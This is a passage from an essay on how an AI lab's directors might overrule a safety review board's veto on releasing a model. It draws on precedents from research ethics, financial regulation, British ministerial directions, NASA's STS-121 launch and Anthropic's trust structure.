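American rules for research on human subjects set no conditions for an override because they do not allow one. Under the federal regulation 45 CFR 46.112, officials at a university or hospital may reject research that its ethics board has approved, but they may not approve research that the board has rejected. A researcher who is turned down can respond to the board's reasons or submit a revised study.

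If the example lab adopted this rule, its directors could stop a release that the reviewers had allowed but could never overrule a refusal. The chief executive would gain nothing by lobbying the directors, though he would have more reason to interfere with appointments to the review board. A mistaken refusal would last until the reviewers changed their minds. That drawback is easiest to justify for irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights.

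The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricts the grounds for an override. It lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American financial regulators, set aside a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule only if the rule would endanger the banking system's safety and soundness or the stability of the financial system. A rule that only costs banks money does not qualify. Two-thirds of the members serving at the time must also agree, which means seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled.

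The Act also regulates how members reach that conclusion. The agency that objects must first try in good faith to settle its concerns with the Bureau, and it must petition the Council within ten days of the rule's publication. Before a member can vote to set the rule aside, the member's agency must consider information from both sides and officially determine that the danger exists. If the Council misses its deadline, the petition fails and the rule stands. The Council is not known to have set aside any rule, so these conditions remain largely untested.

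The lab could copy the idea of a single, narrow ground by allowing an override only when withholding the model would itself put people in serious danger. This would cover the hospital emergency but not lost revenue. But a determined chief executive could describe almost any useful model as life-saving, so the directors would also need to name the people at risk and explain why a smaller release would not protect them.

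Canada limits overrides by making them expire. Section 33 of its Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the "notwithstanding clause", lets a legislature declare by an ordinary majority that a law will operate despite certain rights. The legislature does not have to justify the declaration, but the declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Canadian legislatures normally cannot sit for more than five years, so voters get a chance to replace the members before the declaration lapses. The clause cannot override some rights, including the right to vote.

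When an override expires, decision-makers have to consider it again, but they may reach the same decision. Quebec used Canada's notwithstanding clause in 2019 to protect a law that stops some public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, and renewed it in 2024. At a lab, renewal may be easier to win than the first vote, because by then customers will depend on the model. Expiry also doesn't undo harm that has already happened. A legislature can restore a right it overrode, but a user who learned how to make a weapon from a model will still know how after the lab switches it off.

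### Conditions on the veto itself

A rule can also limit when reviewers may cast a veto. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for universities whose AI research might have military or surveillance uses. In its example, a committee consists of three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. Five of the eight members must vote to block a transfer or deployment, and no supermajority of administrators can override their veto.

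The committee can act only when a case meets criteria written in advance. For autonomous weapons, the research must have a direct application to weapons without meaningful human control, along with a further sign of military interest, such as defence funding. An appeals board can reverse a veto for a procedural or factual error, and the committee reviews every veto once a year. These limits address the concern that reviewers will object to whatever they dislike. But the criteria exclude general-use research without specific evidence of a weapons application, so they could miss a general-purpose model like the example lab's.

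Sahoo and colleagues claim that a veto would turn restraint from a costly individual choice into an enforceable rule. They support this with a small mathematical model. Each institution chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, and its payoff is:

U = *βr̄*(1 − *r*) + *γr* − *κr*²

Here *r̄* is the average restraint of an institution's competitors. The first term is the advantage the institution gains by taking military work that others refuse, the second is the reputation it earns from restraint, and the third is what it loses through restraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best choice, *r* = (*γ* − *βr̄*)/(2*κ*). If every institution chooses the same level, that level is *γ*/(2*κ* + *β*). The paper's default values are *β* = 0.8, *γ* = 0.3 and *κ* = 0.6, which makes voluntary restraint just 0.15.

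For institutions with a veto, however, the model sets restraint equal to the level the veto is supposed to enforce, rather than deriving it. If that level is 0.8, restraint is 0.8, whatever the committee does. The model also assumes that a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable, compared with about 13 per cent in a chain of six people or organisations without one. Because the model assumes that a veto secures restraint, its results are not evidence that one does.

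Under the paper's payoff formula, the veto helps less if only some institutions adopt it. Suppose one of two competitors must keep its restraint at 0.8 while the other chooses freely. The free competitor's best choice is then below zero, so it drops from 0.15 to no restraint. Average restraint rises to 0.4, half of what the model predicts. A veto at one institution still helps in this example, but its rival takes the work it refused, which removes part of the benefit.

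The committee must also cast its veto in time. Under the proposal's procedure for accepting grants, the committee has 30 days to decide, and the grant is allowed if it hasn't responded by then. The table shows how often the committee would block a project it should block, assuming that members vote independently and that five votes are always needed.

| Members who vote | Each recognises 80% of dangerous projects | Each recognises 60% |
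|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94% | 59% |
| 7 | 85% | 42% |
| 6 | 66% | 23% |
| 5 | 33% | 8% |

Even a good committee would miss a third of these projects if two members failed to vote. The university would also have to bring each project to the committee and obey its decision. A pessimistic reader could choose different numbers for each step, but the model's assumption would be justified only if the veto never failed at any of them.

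The paper's historical cases provide some evidence, but they don't isolate the effect of a veto. Sahoo and colleagues note that the number of countries with nuclear weapons has grown from five to nine since 1970, while forecasters had expected 20 or more by the 1980s. But International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors cannot impose sanctions, and North Korea could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Research ethics boards are a closer match. Sahoo and colleagues credit them with making abuses like the Tuskegee syphilis study rare, but comparing the periods before and after can't separate the effect of the boards' power to refuse from the effects of changes in medical norms and federal funding rules.

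### Which grounds should count

The example lab's product team says the graders were too generous. If so, the chief executive should appeal to outside experts rather than ask for an override. The experts would also have to examine the testers' claim that two weeks was too short, because correcting only the error that inflated the score would bias the result towards release.

New evidence should go back to the reviewers as well as to the directors. If a longer test finds that novices using the model make no more progress than those using a search engine, the reviewers may well lift their own veto. If the evidence went only to the directors, nobody could tell from an override whether the two bodies disagreed about the risk or had read different reports. The directors should vote only after the reviewers have seen the evidence and explained why they still object.

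Added safeguards change what the lab is proposing to release. A model with a biology filter, available only to a hundred vetted customers, might deserve approval even if an open release does not. The lab could borrow the Committee's mitigation duty. The product team would pay for the safeguards, and testers would try to break them. The safeguards would have to be in place and tested before the release, and the company would report on them for as long as it sold the model.

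Each of these three grounds may resolve the dispute without an override. That leaves the directors with disagreements about acceptable risk, such as whether a 1 per cent chance of disaster is too high. The directors could then reasonably make the final decision, provided they find that no safer form of release would bring most of the benefit.

The most contested ground for an override is a rival's release of a similar model. Supporters argue that an attacker who can already get the same help elsewhere gains little from a second model. In the earlier calculation, an override needed votes from eight of the nine directors when a wrong override was 50 times as harmful as a wrongly kept block and four out of five vetoed models were dangerous. If the rival's model reduced the added harm from a wrong override to a tenth, seven votes would be enough.

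But a rival's model also reduces the benefit of the lab's release, because the patients, researchers and businesses that could use the lab's model may already be using the rival's. If the added benefit also falls to a tenth, the ratio of harm to benefit returns to 50 and the override needs eight votes again. The largest remaining gain is then the revenue the lab would win from its competitor, which does not justify a risk to the public.

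Some versions of the argument are better. If the lab's model has stronger safeguards than the rival's, it might draw ordinary customers away from a more dangerous product, though probably not attackers, who would prefer the weaker safeguards. A careful company might also need revenue to pay for safety research, or market share to influence industry standards. These benefits are possible but hard to measure, and executives have strong incentives to overestimate them.

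The rival may also withdraw its model or add safeguards later. If the lab has released its own model by then, an attacker can switch to it, and the rival's change achieves less. The argument is strongest when the rival has published its model's weights, because then nobody can take the capability back.

On balance, a rival's release should not be enough to justify an override. It can count as evidence about how much harm the lab's own release would add, but only if independent testers run the same weapons test on both models and get similar results. Anthropic already requires approval from outside management when a case relies heavily on this kind of argument. The lab should also cancel the override if the rival withdraws its model or fixes the weakness.

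### Recusal, timing and expiry at the example lab

The Committee's process lets the interior secretary judge applications from the secretary's own department, and the lab could easily repeat this flaw. At the lab, the chief executive is asking for the override, so he should not vote on it even if he is a director. The employees who built or graded the model know the most about how the test went, so they should appear as witnesses, but they should leave before the directors deliberate.

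The timetable needs a minimum and a maximum. In 2026 the Committee exempted an entire industry in 18 days, but its normal process can take half a year, and a lab's model might be outdated by then. The lab could wait at least four weeks after a veto, long enough for the testers to run a better version of their two-week study, and require the directors to decide within eight. If they failed to decide, the veto would stand. The chief executive could ask again only with new evidence or safeguards.

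The directors should also limit what they approve. The Congressional Research Service stresses that the Committee exempts a project, not a species, so the species stays protected everywhere else. An override at the lab should likewise cover one version of one model, released in one particular way. Permission for "this model and its successors" would change the rule for models that nobody has tested yet.

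Exemptions from the Committee are normally permanent. It can revisit one only if the interior or commerce secretary finds that the project would cause the extinction of a species that the earlier review had missed. A lab that sells access to its model can limit an override to a shorter period, such as six months, because it can still switch the model off. To renew the override, the directors would need as many votes as before, and they would have a record of what users had tried to do with the model. The lab should tell customers the expiry date when they sign up, so that their dependence on the model does not become the main argument for keeping it.

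## Written reasons for an override

Suppose six of the example lab's nine directors vote to overrule the review board. Unless they write down why, nobody outside the room can tell whether they met the conditions for an override. Having to write down their reasons can also make the directors think harder before they vote, and the written statement can show who is responsible for the result.

These benefits depend on when the directors write the statement and who reads it. Writing improves their thinking only if they start before they have made up their minds, and it helps more if the reader might disagree with them. To establish who is responsible, they have to sign before the release, because after an accident some of them may claim they had doubts all along. The statement must then reach somebody who can act on it, such as the shareholders or trust that appoints the directors. Outsiders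 can check a decision years later, but they need the evidence as well as the conclusion. If they see the statement before the release, they may still be able to prevent a mistake.

### Ministerial directions in Britain

British ministers can overrule a senior official's objection to spending, but only in writing. Each government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. *Managing Public Money*, HM Treasury's manual on government spending, requires in its 2025 edition that a proposal have legal authority and fit the budget, meet high standards of public conduct, offer good value compared with the alternatives, and be feasible.

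An official who thinks a proposal fails one of these standards should first look for a way to change it. If the minister insists on going ahead, the official must ask for a written direction and say which standard the proposal fails. Once the minister signs the direction, the official has to follow it "without further ado", though a direction does not make unlawful spending lawful. The official promptly sends the request and the direction to the Treasury, two parliamentary committees and the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. The official also publishes them, unless secrecy is in the public interest.

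The minister can issue a direction without anyone else's vote, so the written record is the main check. Peter Riddell, then chief executive of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Civil Service World that officials and ministers go through "a long period of vigorous argument" before that happens. He added that the official wants the direction as protection when a parliamentary committee asks about the money.

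Ministers have rarely used the power. The Treasury heard of 26 directions between 1990 and July 2000, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HC Deb 24 July 2000 vol 354 cc482-3W*, 2000). The true number was probably higher, because departments did not have to report directions about value for money until December 1994, as the prime minister explained in *HC Deb 23 February 1999 vol 326 c231W* (1999). By April 2024 the total since 1990 had reached 104.

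The government published no ministerial directions from 2011 to 2014, seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020. Most of the 2020 directions concerned support for businesses during the Covid pandemic. The Institute for Government put the average over the previous decade at fewer than three a year. It also found that each direction got less attention from Parliament as the number rose, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*. An AI company that overrode its reviewers every month would have the same problem, because outsiders would soon stop reading its statements.

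### What happened to the projects

In April 2022 the home secretary, Priti Patel, wanted to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would process their claims. *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel (accessible)* (Rycroft, 2022) gave his assessment as her department's accounting officer on 13 April. He called the value for money of the £120 million scheme "highly uncertain", according to *Rwanda asylum scheme will boost Home Office staff wellbeing, Patel says* (Dunton, 2022). Patel replied, also on 13 April, that tackling illegal migration was a top priority, in *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft (accessible)* (Patel, 2022). She expected the scheme to improve the department's finances and the wellbeing of its staff.

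The exchange made it clear who was responsible. Green (2022), in the legal commentary *What the Home Secretary's Ministerial Direction on Rwanda signifies*, pointed out that the direction showed that the department's top official wanted Patel to take responsibility for the decision, not that the scheme was wrong, unworkable or unlawful. It is much less clear whether the exchange made Patel think harder. She answered within a day, and any real argument had probably taken place before either of them wrote a letter.

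The direction was less useful to outsiders who wanted to check the decision. The government announced the scheme on 14 April and published the letters two days later. MPs kept complaining that they had too little information about the spending, so the National Audit Office (2024) investigated the costs. It did not judge value for money, because that depended on whether the scheme would deter people from making illegal journeys. A claim about deterrence is hard to check unless the minister predicts how many people the scheme will deter, and by when.

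In November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful. Labour cancelled the scheme after winning the 2024 election, as the Migration Observatory's *The uncertain financial implications of the UK's Rwanda policy* recounts. By June 2024 the Home Office had spent £715 million on the scheme and a related law, the Illegal Migration Act 2023. Patel's direction did not cause all of that spending, which includes detention costs under the Act. Four volunteers had gone to Rwanda, but no asylum seekers had, according to a department statement in HuffPost UK's *The Tories Spent £715 Million Sending No Asylum Seekers To Rwanda*.

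In *Letter from the Permanent Secretary Matthew Rycroft to Dame Diana Johnson*, Rycroft told two committee chairs that the single direction signed in April 2022 also covered payments to Rwanda in later years, including £50 million expected in 2024–25. Treasury guidance now asks officials to consider whether an old direction still gives enough cover when circumstances change, and to check at suitable stages that the minister still supports it. The example lab's directors would have to do the same because of the six-month expiry date.

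An official may ask for a direction without opposing the policy. In April 2025 the government took control of British Steel's blast furnaces in Scunthorpe to prevent a shutdown. *British Steel* (Markson, 2025) reports that the business department's top official agreed with the decision but could not vouch for its value or feasibility. Safety reviewers might likewise accept that an emergency justifies using a blocked model while recording that they had no time to test it properly.

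The first direction over feasibility came in 2018, when an official warned that the education department was rushing its preparations for T-levels, a new technical qualification. The department introduced them in 2020, with 1,029 students, according to *Ministerial Directions – Examples*, part of a guide to the civil service. The department later delayed several further subjects. The small first intake could reflect either poor preparation or a sensibly cautious start, so the result doesn't clearly prove the official right.

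The number of directions is a poor measure of how often officials changed a minister's mind. Some former civil servants think a threat to ask for one can make ministers consider other options, but nobody publishes a count of those threats. Officials may also stay silent to protect their relationship with a minister. They did not ask for a direction over several projects with serious risks, including FiReControl, a failed reorganisation of the fire service's control rooms.

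The Treasury responded to this kind of silence by requiring officials to write assessments at set points in major programmes, whether or not they object. The National Audit Office's *Accounting Officer Assessments improving decision-making and government's major programmes* explains that the Treasury also required departments to publish summaries after auditors and MPs raised concerns about transparency. The example lab should do the same, because if its reviewers write an assessment only when they block a model, nobody can tell later whether they approved the others after careful study or simply kept quiet.

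### Governments and their central banks

Australia and Canada let their elected governments overrule the central bank, but the government must do so publicly. The rules are meant to protect interest rates from short-term political pressure while leaving the final decision to elected officials.

In Canada, the finance minister can give the governor of the central bank a written directive after consulting the governor and getting the cabinet's approval. The directive must be specific and apply for a stated period. The government has to publish it immediately in its official gazette and present it to Parliament within 15 days, or soon after Parliament returns if it isn't sitting. Parliament created this procedure in 1967, after a bitter dispute between the government and Governor James Coyne, who resigned in 1961.

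Under Australia's Reserve Bank Act 1959, the treasurer and the bank's board must first try to agree on policy. If they can't, the board gives the treasurer a written statement of its position. The government can then decide the policy by formal order, but the treasurer must tell the bank that the government accepts responsibility. Within 15 sitting days, Parliament receives the order, the government's reasons and the board's statement. An independent review recommended abolishing the government's power to overrule the board in 2023, but Parliament kept it when it reformed the bank in 2024.

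Neither government has ever issued a directive to its central bank, probably in part because a public directive might panic markets and a Canadian governor who received one would be expected to resign. But a central bank that wants to avoid a public fight might also give way in private, so the lack of directives doesn't prove that either bank is independent.

Under the Australian rule, Parliament receives the board's own account of the disagreement, so the government can't choose which of the board's arguments to answer. For a lab, this is a clear advantage over the Canadian rule. The example lab's directors could similarly attach the reviewers' unedited objection to their own statement.

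### The launch of STS-121

NASA overruled two recorded safety objections in 2006, when it launched the space shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121. Three years earlier, a piece of insulating foam had broken off Columbia's fuel tank and damaged the shuttle's wing, and all seven astronauts died during the return to Earth. On the next shuttle flight, in 2005, another large piece of foam came off but missed the shuttle.

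NASA removed the part of the foam that had failed in 2005. It left the ice frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam over the brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank. At the flight readiness review in June 2006, Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, both recorded a "no-go". They thought foam from these ramps could destroy the shuttle and wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before flying.

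Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal the decision to launch. They thought the main danger was losing the shuttle, because if the foam damaged it, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for another.

Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, accepted the risk for much the same reason. He also argued that a delay would leave less time to finish the space station before the shuttles retired in 2010, and that rushing later flights could create other dangers. He explained this publicly before the launch. Unlike the engineers' objections before the Challenger launch in 1986, the objections to this launch had reached NASA's head, and he answered them. Discovery lifted off on 4 July and returned safely 13 days later.

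The safe return does not show that Griffin was right. Suppose, for illustration, that the objectors put the risk of losing the shuttle at 1 in 100 and Griffin put it at 1 in 1,000. A safe flight was then 99 per cent likely if they were right and 99.9 per cent likely if he was. Someone who thought the two estimates equally plausible before the launch should afterwards have raised the chance that Griffin's was correct from 50 to only 50.2 per cent. It would take about 250 safe flights in a row to make his estimate ten times as likely as theirs, and the whole shuttle programme flew only 135.

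A disaster would not have shown that he was wrong to launch either, since a reasonable risk sometimes ends badly. The written reasons are more informative than the result because people can check them one at a time. Engineers could compare the foam that came off with what each side had expected, and find out whether a rescue shuttle would have been ready. At the example lab, a year without a biological attack would be almost no evidence of whether an override was right. People could learn much more from a longer test of whether novices can use the model to make a weapon.

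### Answering without obeying at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board can rule that a particular post should stay up or come down, and Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes. Meta can reject these, but it has to respond publicly within 60 days.

In 2023, the board used both powers in a case about Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, who had threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts, and published its reasons.

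In late 2025 the board reported that Meta had carried out, or reported progress on, about three-quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations. That is a high rate for advice, but it combines finished work with promises. The board also distinguishes between changes it can confirm from published information and changes Meta only says it has made. A recommendation can also be easy to accept because it requires little change or because the board expected Meta to agree.

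The duty to respond still makes a refusal visible, which is useful where a company wants advice but wants to keep the final decision. That duty would not be enough for the example lab's weapons dispute. A company can reverse a policy on Facebook accounts within 60 days with little difficulty, but a reply two months after an unsafe release could come too late, so the directors should answer before the release.

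### Does having to give reasons improve a decision?

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review of psychological research by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that expecting to explain a judgement improves it only under some conditions. People think more carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it, and if they don't know what their audience believes. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how the person reached the decision.

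Requiring people to give reasons does more to reduce bias if they know about the requirement before they see the evidence. In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, participants read evidence from a murder case, with the arguments for and against the defendant in different orders. People who didn't expect to explain their verdicts gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Telling participants in advance that they would have to explain their verdicts prevented this bias, but telling them after they had read the evidence did not.

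A duty to explain can also produce rationalisation. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, participants who knew their audience's political views tended to shift their stated views towards the audience's. Those who didn't know gave more balanced accounts. People who had already committed to a position mostly looked for ways to defend it.

This counts against the most natural procedure, in which the directors vote and a lawyer then drafts the statement of reasons. The directors also know that the chief executive, who asked for the override, wants them to agree. Before the directors read the test report, the lab should tell them that they will have to give written reasons. Each director should then write a short private note on the evidence before hearing the others' views. The lab could also give the final statement to an outside scientist whose opinion of the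 model the directors don't know.

Later studies only partly support the advice to judge people on their reasoning and ignore the results. Bart de Langhe and colleagues found in 2011 that people who had to justify their process made better judgements in simple tasks than people who had to answer for their results. The advantage disappeared in complex tasks, where people had to weigh the clues in combination. In 2017, Welton Chang and colleagues described a ten-month tournament in which more than a thousand people forecast world events. Those who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods, though the second group shared more useful knowledge.

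AI directors would get much less practice than the forecasters. They might vote on one or two overrides a year, and most would end without a disaster whatever the quality of the decision, so judging directors only on results would reward luck. To get some of the benefit of both kinds of accountability, the lab could ask directors to predict things that people can check within months, such as the outcome of a repeat test, and then review their forecasts together with their reasons.

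Most of these experiments involved individuals with little to lose. A director who fears a lawsuit or wants the chief executive's support may respond differently, so the evidence is more useful for designing a requirement for written reasons than for predicting how much it will help.

### What AI laws require companies to record

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators.

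The law does not specifically require a company to disclose that its directors overruled a safety reviewer. A developer can publish accurate test results and the safeguards it chose without mentioning that reviewers voted to block the model. But it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so describing a contested assessment as unanimous would be legally risky.

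The law is stricter about changing the rules than about overriding them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The example lab's directors would therefore have to explain raising the limit on the weapons test, but they would have to explain overriding it for one model only if the framework required a statement. A company can make the duty to explain overrides enforceable by writing it into its framework. OpenAI, by contrast, has left some of its internal practices in the Preparedness Framework, outside the document it wrote for regulators.

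New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An override isn't an incident by itself, so the reporting duty may begin only after something has gone wrong.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a statement of reasons. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, normally by the time they put it on the market. They must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. They must also explain how they decided to proceed, including whether outside advice informed the decision. An honest account should mention an override, although the code doesn't require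 a separate record of each one.

The AI Office gets the detailed European report, while the public may see only a summary. California's public reports reach more people but contain less about the decision. The lab's statement should be useful to both regulators and the public, because regulators can ask for missing evidence, and journalists, rivals and customers may notice errors that a small regulator would overlook.

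Sharma proposed in October 2026 that companies name the person who authorises an override and record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot go ahead first and explain later. He also wants companies to specify in advance what evidence triggers a pause and what must change before work restarts. If managers bypass a safeguard, he thinks the matter should go promptly to the responsible board committee, with a plan to correct the problem and clear consequences.

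Sharma's most practical suggestion is that, before the board approves a launch, the finance chief should work out what a 90-day delay would do to the company's cash, its obligations to customers and its staff's pay. At the example lab, those figures would show the directors how much of the pressure to override came from a looming cash shortage. They would also make it harder to present a commercial reason as a scientific one.

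Requiring written reasons would slow urgent decisions, and a company could satisfy the requirement with stock phrases. A short deadline can limit the delay. To prevent empty statements, the company needs to specify what the directors must write.

### What the example lab's statement should contain

Before the lab releases the blocked model, the directors who vote for the override should sign a statement that includes:

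- the exact version of the model, who may use it, and when the permission expires;
- the reviewers' objection, in their own words and unedited;
- the test results, including the dispute over the grading and the testers' complaint about having only two weeks;
- the permitted ground for the override, and an answer to each of the reviewers' main points;
- each director's estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous, and how bad the harm would be;
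- the safer forms of release that the directors considered, and why they rejected them;
- what a delay would cost the company, and any stake the directors have in avoiding it;
- how each director voted, who stayed out of the vote, and who lobbied them;
- the safeguards, with the name of the person responsible for each;
- the result that would make the directors cancel the override, and the date by which they will check for it.

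The list resembles the findings that the Endangered Species Committee normally must make, but it also requires numbers. Separate estimates of the probability and the harm let readers see which of the two the directors and reviewers disagree about. A longer test might settle a dispute about the probability, but it won't help much with one about the size of the harm.

The cancellation clause needs a measurable result, because a promise to "monitor the situation" would give nobody grounds to cancel. For example, the directors might predict that untrained volunteers using the model will complete no more steps of a harmless stand-in for weapons work than volunteers using a search engine. Testers would run the trial within three months. If the volunteers with the model did clearly better, the lab would switch the model off and return the question to the reviewers.

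The lab should then wait a week between signing the statement and releasing the model. During that week the reviewers could correct errors, and a mission guardian could question or replace the directors if it had the power. If the directors cannot explain their decision a week before the planned release, they should not release the model, except in the narrow emergencies described earlier.

### Secrecy

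A full statement could reveal how to misuse the model, which customers are waiting for it or how its defences work. The lab therefore has good reasons to keep parts of the statement secret, but a chief executive could use the same reasons to hide a weak argument.

Under Britain's rules, when a ministerial direction has to stay confidential, the official still sends the papers to the committee chairs and the auditor, and explains when publication should become possible. But outsiders are not even told how many confidential directions exist. *Ministerial Powers* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records that when the Treasury was asked in February 2026 whether ministers had issued any since July 2024, it replied that it does not publish such information.

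The example lab could do better by announcing every override the day it happens, with the number of votes on each side and a summary of the reasons. It would send the full written reasons to the reviewers, the mission guardian and any regulator entitled to see them. California already lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish if they describe the kind of information removed, explain why they removed it, and keep the original for five years. Someone outside management should approve the lab's deletions and set a date to reconsider them.

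### Legal liability

Directors may worry that a frank statement will be used against them in court. If the model helps someone build a weapon, a lawyer for the victims could read out the passage where the directors estimated a 1 per cent chance of disaster and decided to go ahead. Some evidence supports this fear. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save.

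Failing to keep a record also carries legal risk. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, a shareholder sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed, partly because the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. A careful record can show that directors examined a danger in good faith, though it doesn't guarantee that they will win a lawsuit.

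The company could reduce the risk by putting legal advice, which courts will often protect, in a separate document and leaving the facts and reasons in the statement. Lawyers should check the statement for accuracy but shouldn't remove the reviewers' objections. Legislators could stop plaintiffs from using an honest risk estimate as proof of recklessness, though a broad protection would also shelter directors who had acted recklessly and written it down. Until the law changes, some directors will probably write less than they know. A court could also demand the private notes they made before the meeting.

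### Dissenting opinions

A director who votes against the override should be free to attach a dissent, and the reviewers should be able to reply to the majority's reasons. The majority then has to address the best opposing argument, because readers will see it next to the majority's reasons. A dissent also helps later investigators. The recorded objections to STS-121, for example, show which part worried the engineers and what change they wanted.

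Dissents can also do harm. A director might write one to protect her reputation rather than to persuade her colleagues, or hold back an argument until it is too late to discuss it. The lab can limit this by requiring dissenters to circulate a draft before the vote. If the final version contains a new fact, the board should meet again.

Whether to name people is harder to decide. Meta's Oversight Board describes its minority's views without naming the members who hold them, which protects them from outside pressure. The example lab should name the directors who vote to override, because the statement is partly meant to show who is responsible. The reviewers are more vulnerable, since some may be employees whose promotion depends on the people they are criticising. They could sign the version that goes to the mission guardian and leave their names off the public one.

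## Removing the body that holds the veto

Keeping the reviewers' names out of a public statement does little to protect them if the directors can dismiss them. Suppose the example lab needs seven of its nine directors to override a veto but only five to replace a reviewer. Five directors who want the release can then appoint more agreeable reviewers and ask for a new vote. By the earlier calculation, a wrong override passes 0.4 per cent of the time under a seven-vote rule and 9.9 per cent under a five-vote rule, so the five-vote route makes this mistake more than 20 times as likely. The five directors could also keep the reviewers but narrow their powers, for example by taking biological weapons out of their remit.

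Reversing a veto may require replacing only a few reviewers. If the reviewers blocked the model by four votes to three, replacing one of the four is enough. If the vote was unanimous, four must be replaced. Whoever appoints the reviewers can do this without dismissing anyone if all their terms end in the same month. If they serve seven-year terms and one term ends each year, replacing four without dismissals takes four years, far longer than a model stays current.

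The lab could make its reviewers impossible to remove, but then nobody could correct reviewers who were careless, captured or opposed to the company's whole business. Anthropic chose something in between for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and changed the arrangement when it sold shares to the public.

### The trust and its original failsafe

Anthropic, like OpenAI's for-profit arm, is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form permits directors to consider the public but makes them accountable only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore created a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company.

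The trust holds Class T stock, which carries no right to profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) explained that this stock let the trustees elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. Morley and his co-authors had advised Anthropic on the trust as outside lawyers. The trustees must also approve certain Risk Reports, but most of their power lies in choosing directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to persuade the directors to do it, or replace directors who refused.

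Anthropic also created what it called a failsafe, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic did not publish the percentages, and critics objected that nobody could assess the failsafe without them. If the threshold were low, a few large investors might reach it together.

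Some of the numbers became public in June 2024, when a blogger obtained the company's certificate of incorporation, or charter, from the state of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, quotes a clause with two alternative routes. One route required the agreement of three groups:

- a set percentage of the voting common stock held by the founders;
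- at least 50 per cent of the Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round;
- at least 75 per cent of the votes attached to the other voting preferred stock.

The other route required 85 per cent of the votes stockholders could cast on general matters, excluding the trust's own stock. The 75 and 85 per cent thresholds therefore apply to different groups of voters. The post said Anthropic's public description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to this clause, but acknowledged that Anthropic might have meant the separate trust agreement. One date in the certificate depended on when the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, which gave the directors some control over the timetable.

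To protect the trust, its supporters had to block both routes. Blocking the 85 per cent route took more than 15 per cent of the general vote. Blocking the other took enough of the founders' stock, more than half of the Series A stock, or more than a quarter of the other voting preferred stock. If the founders held 20 per cent of the general vote and all refused, they could save the trust by themselves. With 10 per cent they could not, because everyone else together would hold 90 per cent, enough for the 85 per cent route. Both routes counted all existing stock, whether or not its owners voted, so not voting had the same effect as voting against removal.

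The clause left out non-voting stock, which reduced the danger that a large commercial partner would decide the trust's future. But a large enough group of voting investors could still remove the trust's powers, even if every trustee and founder objected.

### The new share classes

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company amended the filing on 2 November. Trading began on 19 November, and the next day Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. The structure described below is therefore in force. The description is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and press accounts of the amended version describe the same division of votes.

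| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

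The trust has kept its power over the board. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. In October they added the physicist Christopher Stubbs, CNA reported in *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the filing, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

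The Class F share is new. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains that each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven control it. All seven are executives or lead parts of the company's work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, need only two of the other five for a majority.

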